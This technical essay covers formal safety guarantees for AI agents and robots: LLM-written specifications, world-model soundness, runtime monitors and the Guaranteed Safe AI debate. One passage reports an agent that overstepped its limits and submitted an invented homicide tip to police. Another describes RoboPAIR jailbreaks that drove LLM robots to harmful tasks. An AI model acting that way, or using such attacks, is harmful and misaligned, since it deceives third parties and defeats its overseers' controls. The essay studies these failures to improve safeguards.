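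Few domain experts, such as nurses, write temporal logic, so developers increasingly use a language model to translate English into formulas. The best-known figures on this come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a planning task and writes its objects, starting state and goal in PDDL. GPT-4o's answers looked valid in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% described the right task. Dantas and colleagues still cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% on this benchmark as evidence that specification is the field's bottleneck.

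Newer models score higher than that. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems and let each model revise its answer up to twice. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% of cases, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 got every case right in both settings. The small GPT-4.1 mini got only 27% and 42% right with the same procedure, so the improvement comes mainly from the models. However, the benchmark is easy in that its descriptions are already close to PDDL and the model is given the predicates and actions. On harder problems with durations and quantities, the automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the two strong models' answers, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Different files can describe the same task, so nobody knows how many of the other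 answers were wrong.

A goal specifies where a plan should end, whereas a constraint also restricts the route. There is less evidence on constraints than on goals. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models handled most requirements well when the trigger, response and time span were easy to separate. The models repeatedly failed on a few requirements, not always those that people had rated as difficult. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell with larger formulas, deeper nesting of time operators and larger automata, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. It is therefore unsafe to leave even a short sentence such as "check the patient before every release" unchecked.

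Models also make errors in choosing predicates. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula in only 8.3% of cases, mostly because it used the wrong predicate names or invented new ones. Software can automatically reject an invented name, but it cannot detect a valid name used in the wrong place, such as `loaded` where a nurse meant `checked`.

Program verification offers larger experiments on the same problem. Verus is a tool that proves that a Rust program meets its contract, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on writing both contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the results that Verus accepted passed three further checks without being flagged: a test for vacuity, a set of sample inputs and outputs, and a comparison with a reference contract.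 In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so [9] would be an acceptable answer for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. Not all flagged contracts are wrong, because the comparison flags any contract that Verus fails to prove equivalent to the reference.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates specifications for 581 programming competition problems by running them on concrete test cases, rather than relying on reference contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models did so for 51% to 58%. These models could often write a correct program for a problem even when they got its specification wrong.

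More recent models, at least in mathematics, often write formal statements that are valid but don't mean what was intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 university-level statements into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced statements that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted their form, in 87.2% of cases, but two language models acting as judges accepted the meaning of only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap was due to real errors. Giving the agent Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps revising a formula until a checker accepts it can therefore drift from what the user asked for.

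GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better without tools. The GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of each model's translations, and a closer review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. Textbook statements define most of their terms, whereas a hospital ward's rule may leave unclear whether one scan covers two medicines for the same patient.

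### Faithful translation of a faulty rule

A translator should also preserve mistakes in its input. If the hospital's manual states a rule wrongly and the model writes a sensible version without flagging the error, the pharmacist who could have corrected the manual never hears of the problem, and staff keep using the faulty manual. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning that they had altered to be false. If Lean could prove the translation of a false step, the translation must have changed the meaning. They call this silent correction, and they call the opposite fault, turning a true statement into a false one, error induction. Their test cannot detect a translation that changes the subject but keeps the truth value.

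All four models trained specifically for Lean silently corrected many errors, and the one that translated true statements best corrected the most on the harder material. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often.

A model can also copy an error from existing software into a specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications from requirements paired with incorrect programs. For one group of programs, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the program's error and 12 that were merely too weak. A developer who wants rules for the delivery robot should therefore give the model the hospital's requirements without the robot's current code, or the formulas may define the robot's existing mistakes as correct.

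### Vacuous rules

One of the silent corrections that Cornish and colleagues found also shows how a formal statement can become vacuous. The original claim was false, and it applied to a real number x satisfying 3ˣ = 5. The translator changed x to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the claim became vacuously true and Lean could prove it.

The same happens with a rule of the form G (p → q) if p can never be true or q is always true, since every trace then satisfies the rule. Wang, Jiang and colleagues test for the corresponding faults in contracts by checking whether Verus can prove that a precondition excludes every input or that a postcondition allows every output. For the robot, a developer can switch off the constraints and use the planner to search for a trace that breaks the rule. For the rule ¬release W checked, it would find the trace load, drive, release. If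 the planner searches the whole model and finds no such trace, the rule forbids nothing in that model.

This check takes little effort and needs no description of what the author intended, but it detects only rules that do nothing. The original release rule passes because it blocks a release before the first scan, but it still lets Ben receive a medicine unchecked. A formula can also be too weak in one place and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. A specification written by a language model allowed any upper-case letter as the result for a lower-case one, and it also excluded punctuation marks, which the function handles correctly. A verifier accepted the specification without errors.

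### The rule nobody wrote

In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the agent to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page contained a police tip form. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described nobody. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities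 criticise Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

Suppose a monitor had enforced those five prohibitions as formulas, such as G ¬login and G ¬purchase. Even with perfect translation and enforcement, the first four would have permitted the tip. The fifth depends on what `destructive` means. A monitor needs a program that computes this predicate, and a developer who had deletions in mind would have written one that ignores tip forms, even though one can argue that a false statement to the police is destructive and that the agent therefore broke an existing rule.

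Forbidding form submissions by default helps more than adding a sixth prohibition. The rule G (submit → approved_form) lets the agent submit only forms on an approved list. It would have stopped the false homicide tip even if nobody had foreseen one, as long as that form was not on the list. It also blocks harmless forms, including search boxes, until someone approves them. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. A list of permitted actions suits the delivery robot, which has few commands, better than a web agent whose "click" command alone can do almost anything.

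Engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing rules before an incident. A team that includes nurses and pharmacists lists the harms that matter, then asks how each command could contribute to one of them. Common questions cover commands that the system gives wrongly, fails to give, gives at the wrong time, or continues for the wrong duration. Asking these questions about `release` reveals gaps that studying the existing formulas would not.

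| Fault in the command | Harm on the ward | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| the drawer opens for the wrong person | someone takes another patient's medicine | G (release → checked) |
| the drawer never opens | the patient misses a dose | none, since the robot may return the medicine |
| the drawer opens too late | the noon dose arrives at three o'clock | none |
| the drawer stays open too long | a visitor takes what is left inside | none while the robot stands still |

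The result is complete only for the harms and commands the team listed. A team that thought of web forms only as a way to fill in surveys would probably have missed harms involving the police.

### Harms outside the logic

Sometimes people state a requirement clearly but no formula can express it. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from colleagues at a company that tests video games, more than half of them from people with no experience of PDDL. Half of the goals had no correct formula. The prompt listed four reasons why a goal might have none: the formalism is too weak, a predicate is missing, an object is missing, or the sentence is too ambiguous. Six models from 2025 answered 92% to 96% of the cases correctly, but each still wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. Such a formula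 is worse than a refusal because it is valid, so the developer believes it covers the requirement.

A missing predicate is the easiest of these to fix. If the robot must keep its drawer shut near visitors, a developer can add `visitor_near` and a sensor that detects it. Other limits come from LTL itself, because each formula is true or false of a single trace. "At most one delivery in 10,000 goes to the wrong patient" describes a rate across many traces, so one wrong delivery doesn't show whether it holds. Some privacy requirements compare traces. If the robot's route must not reveal a patient's diagnosis, an observer must see the same route for a patient with HIV as for one with a broken leg, and no single route can violate that requirement.

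Motion is difficult for a different reason. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, accept that LTL may be the wrong language where safety depends on continuous dynamics. Whether a heavy cabinet can brake before it hits someone depends on speed, load and floor. A designer can add a predicate `can_stop_in_time` and forbid driving when it is false, but safety then depends far more on the software that computes the predicate than on the temporal formula.

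### Who checks the formulas

Expert review removed the last violations in Yang and colleagues' household experiments, but Greenman and colleagues found that even researchers sometimes misread LTL. Three reviewers judged a random sample of Lean translations for Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, and pairs of them agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In another set, the majority approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong. Reference answers need review too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference contracts as suspicious and found probable defects in 36. After they restored a missing guarantee in one of these, 10 of the 11 model-written contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

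A language model is a cheaper reviewer but, on this evidence, a weaker one. The critic that Rosa and colleagues used agreed with human judgement in only 13 of 24 cases, though it was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The judge that Agarwal and colleagues tested missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their test cases caught.

A judge also becomes harder to use as translators improve. Let e be the share of formulas that are wrong, m the share of wrong formulas that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct formulas that it rejects. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

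e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10%, 79% of the rejections are real errors when 30% of the formulas are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of the formulas are wrong. In the second case, a pharmacist reviewing the rejections sees about eleven false alarms for each real error and may well stop reading carefully.

Asking the user a question can prevent errors that no reviewer could resolve. For example, the English rule doesn't specify whether one scan covers two medicines for the same patient, so the software could ask before it writes anything. Rosa and colleagues and Balyo and colleagues both leave such dialogue to future work, so they don't measure how much it helps. It also depends on someone raising the right question.

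Concrete traces are probably the best way to involve people who don't read logic. A program can build an automaton for each of two candidate formulas and search for the shortest trace that one permits and the other blocks. For the original and the repaired release rule, that trace is load, drive to Anna, scan her successfully, drive to Ben, release. A nurse can immediately say that this must not happen, and the program discards the formula that permits it. If the search finds no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent.

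The support for this method is indirect but encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues' test cases include "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break one another's programs, which exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. But examples test only the cases they include. Of the contracts that passed all the sample inputs and outputs in *VerusEval*, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. If both candidate formulas ignore which drawer opens, no trace that distinguishes them will reveal the problem of the wrong box.

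### Rules from the robot's surroundings

Nobody can write a formula in advance for every object a robot will encounter. RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, uses a separate language model to write the formulas during operation. Designers give this model general rules in English. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. The model also receives the robot's list of commands and a map of the objects and places found so far. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so an attacker can't prompt it directly. The model applies each rule to the map and writes LTL formulas, such as one against driving to a particular person. A program combines the formulas into one automaton and checks the robot's proposed plan against it. If the plan fails, the robot gets a safe plan instead.

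Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the formulas. They chose seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They phrased each task in ten ways and tested each phrasing in three simulated settings, which gave 210 trials per attack. The main attack was RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a prompt until the model complies.

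| Simulated trials | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| harmful tasks carried out, direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| harmful tasks carried out, RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| harmful tasks carried out, RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

Across 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. In a further test, the model had to write the formulas without first reasoning step by step, and RoboPAIR's success in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It rose to 25.7% when the model's output was also more random. The automaton enforced the formulas in every version, so the extra failures came from worse formulas. In one example, the model without reasoning left out the rule against driving to a person and banned a doorway entirely.

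The version with reasoning also made a mistake at that doorway. It explained that the robot must leave immediately after going there, and wrote:

G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

F ("eventually") allows the robot to wait in the doorway for most of its run. The predicate also describes the robot's command rather than its position. A robot that drives into the doorway and then inspects something from there is no longer carrying out `goto(doorway)`, so it satisfies the formula while still blocking the exit. With a predicate for the robot's position, G (in_doorway → X ¬in_doorway) would match the explanation.

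RoboGuard can apply a general rule to a drill or a doorway that its designers never saw, but it starts from the rules they chose. If they had left out privacy, nothing would have prompted the model to restrict what the robot inspects. The formulas also depend on the map. In one of the real trials, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people, so at first RoboGuard had no formula forbidding the collision and let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote the formula and blocked the collision.

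## When the world model is wrong

Premise 3 of the deployment argument is that the model covers what the world does. A model of a hospital ward leaves out almost everything about the ward. Most omissions don't affect the release rule, but a single one that does can invalidate the proof.

### Sound models

A model is sound if it permits every transition the world can make. Formally, let α(s) be the model state that describes the real state s. For the delivery robot, α(s) is the list of its four predicates. The model is sound if, whenever an action a can take the world from s to t, the model includes α(t) among the outcomes of a in α(s). Waiting counts as an action because the world can change while the robot stands still.

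A safety proof about a sound model also holds for the real world. Replacing each state in a real run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on with its description gives the sequence α(s₀), α(s₁), α(s₂) and so on. Because the model is sound, it permits each step in this sequence, so the sequence is a run of the model, and the proof covers all such runs. If no run of the model opens the drawer while `checked` is false, no real delivery does either. A sound model may include outcomes that never occur, since these only give the proof more runs to cover.

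A model written in PDDL is rarely sound, because in PDDL anything that an action's effect doesn't mention stays unchanged. The only effect listed for the robot's `scan` action is that `checked` becomes true, so in the model the drawer stays shut and the robot stays at the bedside. Suppose Anna and Ben swap beds after the robot has scanned Anna. The patient beside the robot is now Ben, so `checked` should be false, but in the model only `drive` makes it false. The planner's proof that load, drive, scan, release satisfies G (release → checked) is still correct for the model, but Ben receives Anna's medicine.

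Many omissions are harmless, though. A safety proof relies on a set of states, here called the covered states. The set includes the starting state and excludes every violation, and no permitted action leads out of it. If a visitor blocks the corridor, `drive` leaves the robot where it was, which contradicts the model, but the robot is still in a covered state, so the proof still applies. Premise 3 therefore requires only that, in the real world, every permitted action taken in a covered state leads to a covered state. An engineer can check whether each omission could lead out of the set, which is far less work than describing the ward completely.

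Soundness alone does not make a model's predictions of success reliable. A sound model may list "scan succeeds" as a possible outcome even when the ink on the wristband has faded completely. A planner that relies on this outcome will produce a plan that never finishes, although the robot breaks no safety rule while it keeps trying to scan.

### How small errors add up

Some world models give probabilities instead of a list of possible outcomes, for example a 97% chance that a scan succeeds. These probabilities are never exactly right, so engineers need to know how much a small error at each step can affect a whole delivery.

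Total variation distance measures the error at one step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If scans really succeed 96% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance between the world's next-state distribution and the model's is at most ε in every state and for every action, and that a run has H steps. To bound the effect on the whole run, imagine the world and the model running side by side:

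1. Both start in the same state, and the agent uses the same random numbers in both, so it chooses the same action for as long as the two histories agree.
2. If two distributions are at most ε apart, one can draw the two next states together so that each has its correct distribution and they agree with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. The two runs therefore still agree after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ.
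4. If they agree throughout, the real run breaks a constraint exactly when the model's run does.

It follows that

P(violation in the world) ≤ P(violation in the model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ P(violation in the model) + Hε

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), if a proof rules out violations in the model, the real system meets its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

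With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, Hε is 0.2, and the more exact expression gives 0.18. With a model that is 99.9% right at each step, nearly one delivery in five could therefore be harmful. At 73,000 deliveries a year, the simpler bound allows up to 14,600 harmful ones. To keep the added risk to one in a million per delivery, ε must be at most 0.000001 ÷ 200, or 5 in a billion.

The worst case occurs if the drawer's lock fails with probability ε at each step and the model treats it as infallible. The risk is then exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. But total variation distance also counts harmless errors, such as a wrong estimate of how often the lift is full. For a system with a safety proof, it is enough to count transitions that leave the covered states. If each step leaves them with probability at most δ, the risk over the run is at most Hδ, however wrong the other probabilities are. If only the scan and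 the release can leave the covered states, δ can be as high as 5 in 10 million for each of those two steps. It would still be hard to confirm so small a probability with trials alone.

The bound also requires the error to be small in the states the agent reaches. A model fitted to 10,000 past deliveries may be accurate for similar deliveries, but a planner searches for any sequence of actions the model permits, including those the model permits by mistake. If the model wrongly represents a store room as a corridor, the planner may find a shortcut through it that no past delivery took. The error along the planner's routes can be much larger than the error in the data.

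### Where models fall short

World models omit or misstate at least five kinds of things, and these errors affect both robots and software agents. The refund system in this table is also an invented example.

| Source of error | Delivery robot | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| missing effect | opening one drawer also loosens the worn latch of the next | a refund also cancels the rest of the order |
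| outside event | two patients swap beds | a nightly program closes old accounts |
| other people and agents | a nurse takes the medicine from the open drawer for someone else | a second agent refunds the same order |
| stale state | a doctor changed the prescription after the robot loaded it | the customer changed the payment method after the check |
| changed tool | a scanner update reports success for any readable wristband | a new version reads amounts in pence instead of pounds |

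These errors call for different precautions. Repeated tests can reveal a worn latch, because it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. People, however, adapt to a robot, and nurses who learn that it always waits may start to use its open drawer as a shelf. Checking the prescription again just before the release removes most of the risk from stale state. A changed tool can invalidate a model that was correct when the engineers finished it. A hospital can refuse scanner updates until someone has tested them, but a company whose agent calls another firm's server may not learn that the software has changed.

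### The price of caution

A useful world model has to exclude some outcomes, and each exclusion is a claim about the world that could be false. A model that lets every action lead to every state is sound, because it permits everything the world can do. But under that model even `load` might open the drawer for a stranger, so the monitor has to block every action, and the safe success rate is zero.

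Suppose an engineer adds bed swaps to the robot's model, where a swap can happen at any moment and makes `checked` false. The monitor then blocks every release, because a swap could always occur after the scan and before the drawer opens. The engineer can restore deliveries by making each scan expire after two seconds and assuming that nobody swaps beds within that time. The proof then depends on this assumption, though nurses can easily judge it.

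People are the hardest part of the ward to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing them by nondeterminism, which means giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The model stays readable because it doesn't need to predict what anyone will do. But if the set lets visitors reach into an open drawer at any time, every release could be harmful, and if it leaves this out, the model will sooner or later be wrong. Changing the ward can help more than changing the model. For example, if the robot carries one medicine at a time, its drawer is empty once the patient has the medicine.

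### Models written by language models

Experts need months or years to write a formal model of a large software system, according to *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests whether language models can write such models for eleven real pieces of software. One of the simplest is a 213-line lock from an operating system, and the longest is the 5,360-line procedure that servers in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, use to elect a leader. The language model is allowed to read the source code and writes the formal model in TLA+, a specification language that includes LTL. Programs then check whether the formal model's syntax is correct, whether it runs, whether it conforms to the real code, and whether it has the safety and liveness properties that the real system should have, which the benchmark calls invariants.

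The conformance check tests the model's soundness on a sample. The evaluators add logging statements to the real code, run it, and check whether the model permits what the code did. A model that permits everything would pass this check but fail the invariant check, so the two scores are informative only together.

In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, newer language models averaged close to 100% on syntax, about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the simple locks but scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

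Many of these models describe a textbook version of the system. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude to model the database Etcd, it reproduced a specification from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. Such a model can be dangerous. For example, when a real ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its own round counter and then processes the message. In Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a server could process a message only if the message's round was no later than its own. The model thus excluded a step that occurs in every election, and a proof based on it would not apply to anything that happens after that step.

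The same model kept a server's old vote alongside its new one, whereas the real code overwrites the old vote. SIGOPS classifies this as a model reaching states that the real system cannot reach, which by itself would only cause false alarms. But the model also lacked the real system's transition, which discards the old vote, so it was unsound here too.

Agents that can read the code and run the checks themselves do much better. Specula, an agent built for this work, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks, though its developers also run the benchmark. The 46% describes language models working without such tools and is no longer the best AI result. Even full marks cover only the transitions in the recorded runs. In one test, no run had used a particular way of upgrading a lock, so the check had no cases for it. The benchmark tasks are also easier than modelling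 a hospital ward in one respect, because a ward has no source code to read.

A model checker can give the correct verdict on a plan even when the formal model it checks is wrong. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate each English plan from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, into a formal model and an LTL goal. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan was valid. For comparison, GPT-5 also judged the plans directly.

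| GPT-5's method | Plans without a verdict | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| formal model, checked by NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

The formal method got about 89% of all plans right, counting those without a verdict as failures. Some of the models GPT-5 produced also passed the check without fully matching the plan they were meant to describe. Dantas and colleagues cite this study as an example of verification that may rest on inaccurate models. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to "low", and newer LLMs would probably make fewer mistakes. An advantage of the formal method is that engineers can find such errors by inspecting the model, but this requires someone to carry out the inspection.

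### EvoPlan

A robot can also correct its model while it operates. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), a system for wheeled robots, starts with an incomplete map and no model of how pedestrians move. A language model proposes a plan, and a separate program checks it against a PDDL model. Navigation software turns each action into a route, and another program checks the route against a rule about motion. If the robot then finds its path blocked, the system adds this fact to the planning problem, removes the transition that failed and requests a new plan.

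Nukapotula and colleagues derived the rule about motion from recordings of people steering a robot along pavements. They altered the recordings to create bad examples, such as driving too fast or crowding someone, and used a search program to find a formula that separates the originals from the altered versions. The formula is written in a logic similar to LTL that can refer to measured quantities. Among other things, it requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times. EvoPlan's guarantee is relative to this formula, so it covers only norms that the bad examples and the measured quantities can represent.

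In simulation, the robot ran five missions in a factory with 9 to 15 people walking about. It completed every planned route and avoided collisions in four missions. In the fifth, it met the densest group of people, could not find an acceptable new route in the time allowed, and came into contact with someone. In a further series of runs, the robot kept about a metre away from everyone when there were 10 pedestrians, but averaged about 2.5 collisions per run when there were 50. A route that is far enough from people when the software checks it may be too close once they have moved.

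Nukapotula and colleagues also drove a real robot through a six-region office. In six complete runs, its software reacted 28 times to people coming too close, typically within 220 milliseconds. The closest approach was 0.975 metres, slightly under the 1-metre limit. The median time to produce a new plan was 18 seconds, so the robot could not rely on replanning to avoid a moving person. These runs are weak evidence for the learned rule, because a simpler distance monitor triggered the new plans. They do show that the robot could cope, at least in this office, with conditions that its first plan did not describe.

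### ModelPlex

A program can also check throughout a run that reality still fits the model. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method that derives such a check from the verified model. They designed it for software that controls physical machines, such as cars or robots, and the check works whether a language model or an ordinary controller chooses the commands.

The engineer first models one control cycle, including the possible commands and the differential equations for the resulting motion, and proves that repeating the cycle can never lead to an unsafe state. ModelPlex then checks whether the model has a run from x, the state measured before a cycle, to x⁺, the state measured after it. To avoid solving the differential equations while the robot drives, ModelPlex uses a theorem prover in advance to turn this check into inequalities between x and x⁺ and to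 prove that the model has such a run whenever they hold. The robot's computer then only has to insert the measurements.

If the inequalities hold after every cycle, the real run is a run of the model, and the safety proof applies to it. The model therefore only has to permit what the world has done so far, not everything it could do. If the world does something the model doesn't permit, ModelPlex hands control to a fallback.

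Suppose that in the delivery robot's model, braking reduces the robot's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second. The robot can then stop from 1 metre per second within half a metre. The monitor checks the speed every 0.1 seconds, so after one cycle of braking from 1 metre per second it should measure at most 0.9. On a wet floor it measures 0.95 and raises the alarm after that single cycle. But at this rate the robot needs a metre to stop. If it started braking 0.6 metres from a trolley, it will hit the trolley at about 0.6 metres per second despite the alarm.

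To leave enough time, ModelPlex has another monitor that looks one cycle ahead. The engineer states how far the real system may differ from the model, for example that the brakes always work at least half as well as assumed. The monitor accepts a command only if the fallback would still be safe after the next cycle under that worse assumption. The robot would have to start braking a little over a metre from the trolley. Before each command reaches the motors, a third monitor checks whether the verified controller could have chosen it.

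ModelPlex can detect departures from the model only in quantities that the model includes and the sensors measure. The braking model has a variable for speed, so the monitor detects the wet floor through its effect on speed. If the model doesn't represent which patient is in which bed, a bed swap changes none of the monitored values. Faulty sensors can also make a wrong model appear to fit.

### Bounding what a tool can do

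A software agent's world model includes the descriptions of its tools, which are usually a few sentences of English written by each tool's developer. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the text's length to a server that collects usage statistics. For a company with secret source code, even this may be a leak.

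One remedy is to derive the world model from the tool's code. An analysis program follows every path the code could take and lists all the effects, such as writing to a file or sending data over the network. Because it considers every possible execution, it tends to list too many effects. For the file tool, it reports that the code may write to any file, since the path becomes known only when the agent calls the tool. A rule that allows writing only within the project's folder would therefore block the tool completely.

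To make the tool usable again, its developer puts a small sandbox around each effect. The sandbox checks the actual path or network address at the moment of the call and blocks the call if its rules forbid that path or address. The analysis program then checks that every effect has a sandbox and that nothing in the tool can change the rules before they reach the sandbox. The agent's software compares the list of effects with the user's policy before each call.

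Adam and colleagues tested a prototype in three situations, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. In one, an agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| one fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
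| code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Code analysis alone was cautious enough to block a legitimate file change along with all the harmful versions. Three situations are too few to establish how often the combined method works, and the experiment depended on somebody supplying the right policy for each call. The prototype handles tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably. The analysis also stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service.

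The method could also catch tools that change after the analysis. A full version would use remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server confirms that the running program is the one that was analyzed. After an update, the tool would need a new analysis before the agent could use it. Attestation protects against changes in the tool's code, but it cannot show what happens inside a bank's web service when the tool sends it a request.

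### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of guarantee to powerful AI in general. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

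"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, the model is proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can combine several levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

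Critics object that nobody can build an adequate model of an open setting. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the main critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A critic in the comments on that post calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative. The critic supports runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. The same discussion includes a challenge to explain how to write a sound model of human psychology, since the proposal is meant for AI systems that might manipulate people. Physics can't fill this gap, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

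One of their three replies to the objection about complexity is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, similarly replies to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. This answers the charge that the approach demands perfection, but someone still has to justify the failure rate it does guarantee. The Hε bound shows that an error of one in a thousand per step is already far too large for a long run.

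Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a model can be accurate enough for one plan without covering every situation a safety proof has to cover. For example, an AI might know enough about one bank to rob it without anyone being able to describe everything that could go wrong in banking. The argument also doesn't help with the delivery robot, which can harm a patient without being good at planning.

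Their third reply, the most convincing, is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A hospital that relies on a year of trouble-free trials, for example, assumes that next year's patients and staff will behave like this year's. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, so this reply supports using world models without showing that they can be good enough.

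The objection to runtime monitoring is weaker. A guarantee that depends on a model is worth more when a program checks that the model still applies, as ModelPlex does. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their own example of a self-driving car, which switches to a backup system when its assumptions fail. The dispute therefore matters most where nobody can list the relevant behaviours or measure the relevant quantities, as with a chatbot that advises millions of people. It matters much less for a robot with five commands on one ward, especially if the hospital is willing to change the ward to fit the model.

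### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. ARIA (2025) originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system with a formal world model and safety specifications that would keep other AI agents within safe limits. The programme was to demonstrate the gatekeeper on physical systems as well as software.

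ARIA has since changed course, moving £18 million of the programme's money from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. The tools are also meant to include runtime checks that incoming observations still fit the model. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the change to frontier models improving faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

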